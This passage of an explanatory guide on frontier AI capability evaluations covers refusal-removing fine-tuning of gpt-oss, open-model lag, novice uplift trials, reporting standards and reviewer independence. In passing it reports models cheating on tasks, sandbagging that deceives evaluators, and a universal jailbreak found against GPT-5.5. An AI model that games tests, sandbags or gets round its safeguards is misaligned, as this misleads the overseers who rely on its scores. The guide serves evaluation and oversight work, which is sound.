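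Davidson and colleagues took these figures from other researchers' papers, and most apply to only one kind of task. The figures are now mainly of historical interest because developers have since built step-by-step reasoning and tool use into their models, so a user in 2026 cannot add the same gains again. But scaffolds still make a large difference, as the 37-point gap between GPT-6 Astra's two best scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed.

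Davidson and colleagues suggested that developers keep a "safety buffer" by putting protective measures in place at a capability level below the one they currently consider dangerous. The buffer leaves room for capability gains from techniques that nobody has invented yet.

### Fine-tuning an open model

Someone who has a model's weights can train it further, and testing only the released version will not show what the model could do after that training. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues at the company tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

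Wallace and colleagues first described the attacker as a technically skilled group with good training software, relevant data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. They then trained one version of the model to stop refusing requests and others to become more skilled in each field. Refusals of unsafe requests fell to nearly zero, and general ability did not decline.

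The biology version improved substantially on many tests, partly because it no longer refused to answer. It still scored below o3, an earlier OpenAI model, on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests, where it led by one point. It also remained worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. On four outside tests from the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average.

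Fine-tuning made little difference in cybersecurity. The gain on professional-level challenges was within the margin of error, and every model scored zero on simulated networks unless it received hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals gave the attacker no advantage. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management and giving up too early. Other techniques, such as choosing the best of several possible next steps, added no more than four percentage points.

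OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below the "High" level in its safety framework. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach "High" in either field.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may have underestimated what an attacker could achieve, because they used limited training data and simple scaffolds. They also fine-tuned gpt-oss but not the other open models they compared it with, which probably made its advance over those models look larger than it was.

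#### METR's review of the method

OpenAI asked METR and other outside reviewers to examine the method before the release. METR (2025) reports that it made 17 recommendations and considered 6 of them highly urgent. OpenAI said it had adopted 9 of the 17. METR classed 5 of the urgent ones as implemented and 1 as partially addressed.

Several recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, a test of finding errors in laboratory protocols. OpenAI's o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all but ProtocolQA, so much of the case that a model was below "High" could depend on this one test. OpenAI found that an earlier version of the test had overestimated performance, corrected it and retested all the models. OpenAI also added training data that required the model to find deliberate errors in protocols, which made the attempt to raise its ProtocolQA score more serious.

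OpenAI partially addressed the recommendation to state clearly what would make a model "High". It told METR that it had set thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but did not disclose them or explain how it had chosen them. Outsiders can therefore see how much fine-tuning raised the scores, but not how close the model came to the thresholds.

METR's review was useful but narrow. OpenAI asked only for changes it could make within 14 working days. METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea, or consider attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that required OpenAI to approve the published account. METR says it removed one reference to a confidential draft at OpenAI's request, but that OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions.

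The method still applies to the much stronger open models of 2026, although the result does not. A developer could repeat the method before each release.

### How soon open models catch up

A closed model's safeguards include refusals, monitoring, bans and access limits. They reduce what a user can get from the model, but they can fail, so an evaluator should estimate capability both with and without them. Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests as an approximate upper limit on what someone who got past o3's safeguards could achieve.

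The developer of an open model cannot monitor private copies, ban their users or withdraw the model, and users can often remove its refusals. Safeguards hardly interfered with UK AISI's tests of the open models. The Decoder reports a similar result for Kimi K3, a later open model that UK AISI tested together with its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

A closed model's safeguards therefore limit access to an ability only until an open model acquires it. Three estimates suggest how long that takes:

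| Source | Field | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability index | 4 months on average since January 2026 |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

The general lag was 8 points on Epoch AI's index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The true lag may be larger if, as Epoch AI suspects, developers of open models train more aggressively for particular benchmarks.

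UK AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On short cybersecurity tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On a simulated company network, it only matched Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. UK AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap seemed to be closing. UK AISI thinks its set-up slightly underestimated the open models, because it did not try to improve their performance.

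The October figure, for GLM-5.3, comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Epoch AI and UK AISI use different tests, so the figure does not show that the gap has widened since July.

The gap also varies with the skill. The Decoder reported that Kimi K3 was far behind the leading US models at writing exploits. But in November 2026, the evaluation company Vals found a smaller gap at breaking into two simulated company networks. According to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, a Romanian report based on a WIRED article, an open DeepSeek model completed 73% of objectives and a restricted OpenAI model about 81%. In the harder scenario, DeepSeek's model completed 21 of 31 objectives and OpenAI's completed 27. An attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek's model and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's, so an attacker could make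 several attempts with the open model for the price of one with the restricted model.

A developer's argument that safeguards keep a dangerous ability out of reach may hold for only about half a year. That figure is the average time open models have lagged in the past, and they could take longer to match a sudden advance by closed models. UK AISI cautions that its result does not predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

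### What novices achieved in a laboratory

People may also get less from a model than its score suggests. The best evidence is the laboratory trial CSIS cites, which Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran with 153 people and reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The participants, mostly undergraduates, had little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five tasks that together imitated making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

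Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 people to use leading models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers, which screen for dangerous content. The people judging the results did not know each participant's group.

The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 with a model did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without one (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance.

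Other results were more favourable to the models. Of the people with a model, 68.8% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance. Those with a model also grew cells about six days earlier and tended to get further through all the tasks. Hong and colleagues combined the results and estimated that a model made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The evidence is therefore consistent with anything from a slight handicap to a substantial benefit. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had completed the tasks, so it deserves less weight than one planned in advance.

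The trial was also too small for such difficult tasks. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of people without a model and 40.4% of those with one to complete the central tasks. Actual completion rates were so low that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It is therefore much better evidence against a very large effect than against a modest one.

Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not have recognised wrong answers or known what to ask next. Experts write biology benchmark questions in technical language, so this would explain why the models' high scores did not lead to more success. The models often gave incorrect genetic sequences and materials for one of the tasks. People who used the models more did not do better at growing cells, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

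An evaluator should not treat 1.42 as a fixed conversion from benchmark scores to real help. The trial used models from mid-2025, and both the models and people's skill at using them have since improved. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate. On the other hand, a novice working alone would have to find an equipped laboratory, obtain materials and combine the steps into one project, none of which the trial required.

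### Work that passes the tests but needs repair

A model's output can pass an automatic test and still not be ready to use. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source software projects. Its code passed the projects' tests 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 points. METR then reviewed 15 pieces of this work by hand and found that none was ready to add to the project. It estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to fix each one. METR advised readers not to take the exact numbers too seriously, because the sample was small.

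A larger study gave a less extreme result. METR (2026) asked four people who maintain open-source projects to review 296 pieces of code that five AI models had written for SWE-bench Verified, mixed with 47 human-written repairs that the projects had already accepted. The reviewers were not told which were which. They accepted only 68% of the human repairs, so METR expressed each model's acceptance rate as a share of that figure. The adjusted acceptance rates were still 24 percentage points lower than the models' scores on the automatic tests. The reviewers would have rejected roughly half of the code that passed the tests.

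METR does not consider this result a firm limit on what the models can do. The models had one attempt and no chance to respond to criticism, whereas human programmers usually revise their work. Better prompting might also have fixed many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so later models might do better.

These results are only partly relevant to danger, because an attacker has different standards from a software maintainer. The reviewers rejected some code for poor style, which would not stop an exploit from working. They rejected other code because it failed to fix the problem or broke something else, and such faults could ruin an attack. An evaluator should therefore have an expert judge whether the output would be useful to the user described in the threat model.

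How much a fault in the output matters also depends on the user's skill. A specialist might fix in less than an hour a fault that a novice could not fix at all, so the same output can be nearly as good as a finished product for the specialist and worthless to the novice.

### Stating the margin

The evaluator has to combine these estimates separately for each user. Suppose a model has a 5% chance per attempt of producing an exploit that passes an automatic test. A skilled group with its own copy of the target software can repair minor faults, test each exploit offline and make 50 attempts, which gives it a 92% chance of at least one success. A novice attacks a live system, cannot repair the half of the exploits that have faults, and has a one in five chance of getting caught after each failure. The faults reduce the novice's chance per attempt to 2.5%, and the chance of succeeding before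 getting caught is about 11%.

For a time horizon, the evaluator can multiply the estimated gains. Suppose the measured horizon is 2 hours, and the evaluator estimates that a larger budget would lengthen it by a factor of 1.5, a better scaffold by 1.3 and fine-tuning by 1.2. The estimate would then be about 4.7 hours. The true figure may be lower if the changes solve some of the same problems, or higher if one makes another more effective, so it is better to test the changes together.

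If the threat requires a horizon of 20 hours, the margin is a factor of about 4.3, which leaves room for a twofold error in the original measurement. If the threat requires only 6 hours, the margin is a factor of 1.3, too small to support a claim of safety.

An evaluator who cannot run these experiments should say so and leave a larger margin for error. The estimate also needs an expiry date, because scaffolds improve, prices fall and open models catch up.

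## Reporting the result and judging someone else's report

Most readers of an evaluation report cannot repeat the tests, because the tasks are private and the developer may have given the evaluator a version of the model that nobody else can use. They can only judge whether the conclusion follows from what the evaluator wrote down. To make that possible, a report should state at least ten things:

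| Item | Why the reader needs it |
|---|---|
| Model version and active safeguards | A refusal can look like a lack of ability, and another version may be stronger |
| Scaffold and tools | GPT-6 Astra scored 63% on one benchmark with one scaffold and almost 100% with another |
| Budget, including reasoning effort | A score that is still rising at the limit is only a lower bound |
| Number of attempts, and how the evaluator combined them | A task solved once in ten attempts is different from one solved every time |
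| Human comparison | "Better than experts" means little unless the reader knows who the experts were and how they worked |
| Treatment of cheating | The choice of rule moved GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon from 11 hours to more than 270 |
| Error | A difference between two models may be due to chance |
| Comparison models | Familiar models show whether the set-up works and how large the advance is |
| Threshold, fixed in advance | An evaluator who sees the score first can choose a threshold to suit it |
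| Result that would have changed the decision | If no score could have changed the decision, the test was not a reason for it |

The last two items are easy to supply. Before testing, an evaluator might write that they will run a trial with people if the model solves more than three of ten tasks. A score of two then supports the decision to skip the trial. Without that written rule, the reader cannot tell whether the evaluator would also have skipped the trial after a score of six.

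The first item can be harder than it looks, because developers often change safeguards just before a release. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that UK AISI needed six hours of expert work to find a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI said its own tests confirmed that it had fixed the problem, but UK AISI could not properly test the final configuration. A reader therefore needs to know which configuration each result applies to, not just the model's name.

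### The STREAM standard

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a more detailed list after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. It covers benchmarks on chemical and biological weapons, though they expect that evaluators could easily extend it to other fields. The criteria fall into six groups:

- **Threat relevance:** the threat model, the results that would rule a dangerous capability in or out, and an example question with a response
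- **Construction and scoring:** the number and type of questions, how the developer made and checked the grading criteria, and how well graders agreed
- **Elicitation:** the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, and the techniques used
- **Model performance:** averages or maximums, uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions
- **Baseline:** who the human participants were and how their test differed from the model's, or a reason for having none and another point of comparison
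- **Interpretation:** the overall conclusion, what would falsify it, predictions for the near future, the time allowed for studying the results before release, and any notable disagreements about them

The detail about question types matters because developers modify published tests. For its o3 model, OpenAI changed ProtocolQA from multiple-choice to open-ended questions to make it harder and more realistic. This was probably an improvement, but a reader who missed the change might have compared o3's score with scores on the easier version.

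Some details could help someone build a weapon. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers leave these out of the public report, show them to an independent body such as a government institute, and publish a statement from that body. This is a sensible compromise as long as the developer does not use it to hide details that are merely embarrassing.

STREAM's main limit is that it covers only the quality of reporting. A developer could run a poor test and still meet every criterion, although readers would find the faults more easily. STREAM's summary checklist also has no item on cheating by the model, which is rare on short questions but can decide the result when an agent works for hours.

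### The list applied to a report on GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) published a short summary of its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. The summary concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research. The ten items give a mixed picture:

| Item | What METR reported | Answered? |
|---|---|---|
| Version and safeguards | Access to the final version and a "railfree" one, presumably without the usual safeguards | Partly. METR does not state which version produced the time horizon |
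| Scaffold | METR's own ReAct scaffold, on its Time Horizon 1.1 tasks | Yes, though OpenAI also supplied a guide to its Codex scaffold and METR gives no result for it |
| Budget | Nothing | No |
| Attempts | Nothing | No |
| Human comparison | Results in hours of skilled human work | Only on METR's other pages, which describe the people |
| Cheating | A definition, two examples, and results under three rules | Yes, except for the cheating rate itself |
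| Error | 95% intervals for two of the three results | Mostly |
| Comparison models | Sol is not significantly beyond the state of the art | Partly. METR names no models and gives no scores |
| Threshold | OpenAI's "Critical" level for AI self-improvement | Partly. METR gives no score that would correspond to it |
| Result that would have changed the decision | Nothing about capability | No |

Some of these gaps are minor. METR describes its usual number of attempts elsewhere, and a reader can reasonably assume that it used that number here.

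The missing comparison scores are more serious. METR relied partly on OpenAI benchmark scores for its conclusion, and not on its own time horizons, but it published none of those scores. Readers can therefore check the time horizons much better than the evidence behind the conclusion.

Reading two reports on the same model together can also show how much one supports the other. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic states that its internal measures show no sustained doubling in the pace of development attributable to AI, and that external testing produced findings consistent with this. METR, one of the external testers, had access to the model for 10 business days and used five tasks. But METR (2026) states that it did not intend its work to verify compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies. The word "consistent" is accurate, but a hurried reader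 could easily take it to mean that METR had confirmed the result.

### What the EU code asks of the tests

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets a minimum standard for both the tests and the reports. The European Commission describes it as a voluntary tool that developers can use to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety and security chapter applies only to developers of the most advanced models.

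Appendix 3.2 of that chapter covers elicitation. Developers have to use state-of-the-art methods that reduce two risks: that a weak set-up hides what the model can do, and that the model deceives the evaluator, for example by sandbagging. The methods include changing the computing budget, scaffold, tools and prompts, and fine-tuning the model. At a minimum, the evaluator has to match:

- the elicitation ability of the people likely to misuse the model in the scenario under study
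- the way people are expected to use the model, for example with an equivalent scaffold and tools

Under the first requirement, the right set-up depends on the threat model. A simple scaffold and a limit of $10 per attempt might be enough for a scenario about a lone novice, but not for one about a state's hacking unit. Readers therefore can't tell whether the developer met the standard unless the report names the likely misuser. Even then, it is hard to check, because nobody outside a criminal group knows exactly how good the group is at getting results from a model.

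The code also requires developers to bring in independent external evaluators. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a developer is exempt if it cannot find a qualified evaluator or can show that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. Comparable benchmark performance is part of the case for similarity.

The second exemption could let a dangerous model through if the developer chose the wrong benchmarks. Opus 5 and Mythos 5 had almost the same general score, yet Mythos 5 produced 1.7 times as many working Firefox exploits. To support a claim that two models are similarly safe, a developer needs to use benchmarks from each area of danger and list the results separately.

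### Thresholds without measurable conditions

An evaluator can compare a result with a threshold only if the threshold is clearly defined. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) assessed twelve developers' policies for managing catastrophic risks. It used 65 weighted criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

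All twelve scored below 25% on defining their risk tolerance, which is the greatest risk a company will accept, expressed as a probability and a severity. Their thresholds often depended on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", with no measurable condition. Stelling and colleagues want developers to pair each measurable sign of risk with a measurable standard for safeguards. For example, a developer might promise that if a model completes a simulated company network in more than one attempt in ten, its safeguards must withstand 40 hours of expert attack before release.

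The low scores show that outsiders often cannot tell when a company has crossed a limit it set for itself. This matters legally in California, where a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, because a vague framework is hard to violate. The scores do not show that the companies test their models carelessly. Stelling and colleagues assessed written commitments, not practice, and acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

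A numerical threshold can still leave room for dispute, as Anthropic's threshold of a twofold acceleration shows. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, from her reading of the report and Anthropic's policy, the company had already crossed the threshold.

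But the threshold counts only acceleration caused by AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with great uncertainty. If the pace rose to 1.9 times the old rate, AI would account for 80% of the extra 0.9, or 0.72. AI alone would then have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate, just below the threshold. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 3 instead of 1.9, and the same calculation then gives 2.6, well above the threshold. Such a threshold needs rules for deciding how much of the acceleration AI caused and for handling uncertain estimates.

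### Who checks the developer

An outside reviewer can see evidence that a developer will not publish. The reviewer can also judge whether a conclusion is right separately from whether the report supports it, two questions that readers tend to confuse.

In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed part of a risk report in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research in any field. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with too few people and overly coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on that evidence alone, but accepted it because of information that had emerged since the model's release,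 including the results of METR's own evaluations.

METR reached a similar verdict when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by the same model. It agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it judged several supporting claims weak. METR was more confident because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident, which is evidence a developer doesn't have when it decides whether to release a model.

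Reviews can also arrive too late to affect a release. In its system card for Opus 5.5, dated 22 September 2026, Anthropic relied on its August risk report to judge that the risk from misalignment was low. METR published its review of that report's misalignment section on 20 October, four weeks after the system card.

#### How independent the reviewers are

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR accepts no payment for this work but accepts free access and tokens from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. METR uses these for its own research as well as for evaluations, so it would lose that support if a company ended the relationship.

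METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published text. METR informally understood that the staff would check only for confidential information, and says it didn't change any conclusions because of their review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. For Opus 5.5, METR wrote the first draft, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text.

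An evaluator can avoid these conditions by testing a model without the developer's help. Only 3 of the 15 evaluations on METR's list had no company involvement, and all three tested models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba, which publish their weights. If the model is closed, an independent evaluator has to wait for the release and test the public version, with its safeguards on and its reasoning hidden.

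Companies can remove very different amounts from a review. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR stated that the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted it. In November, METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages on the pace of its research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still disclose that the passages were missing and which findings depended on them. Readers should look for such a statement in any outside review, because it shows how much they have to take on trust.

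### When to test again

A result can go out of date because newer models are more capable, or because people find new ways to use the same model.

For newer models, an evaluator can estimate how long a safety margin will last. If time horizons double every d months and a threat requires a horizon m times as long as the one measured, the typical leading model will reach the required level after:

months = d × log₂ m

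In February 2026, UK AISI estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for cybersecurity tasks. At that rate, a margin of a factor of 4.3 lasts about 10 months, and a margin of 1.3 lasts less than 2 months. These are upper limits for planning, because a model above the trend will use up the margin sooner.

For a model already in use, four kinds of change should lead to a new test:

| Change | Why the old result may no longer hold | What to run again |
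|---|---|---|
| New scaffold | Better memory or planning can turn failures into successes | The danger tasks that the model failed |
| New tool | The tool may supply a skill that the model lacked | Every danger test in which that skill was the obstacle |
| Further training | The model may have gained skills or lost refusals | The broad suite, then danger tests in the fields that improved or that the training covered |
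| Wider access | The earlier judgement may have assumed a few trusted users | Tests of the safeguards, and the estimate of what the new users could achieve |

A developer can avoid some repeat assessments by stating in advance which model changes its conclusion covers. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) notes Anthropic's claim that its assessment of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would also apply to future models within a specified scope. Similarly, METR extended its earlier conclusion about GPT-5 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max partly because it saw no risk-critical changes in the model's architecture, training incentives or available actions. A model outside the stated scope needs a new assessment, even if its general score has barely changed.

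A faulty safeguard should also prompt a review of the risk rating. According to a blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), Anthropic disclosed that a gap in its classifiers had gone unnoticed for eleven months, and it revised its earlier risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons. The model's capability had not changed, but the rating had depended on the classifiers working.

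Because nobody can be sure of noticing every such change, a report should also have an end date. A figure can change within a few weeks. In its system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic estimated that its progress had accelerated to 1.7 times the earlier rate, and METR's estimate rose to 1.9 once it included newer, unreleased models.

Repeating the old test is not always enough. The same blogger notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability have saturated, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The evaluator may need to build harder tasks before the end date.
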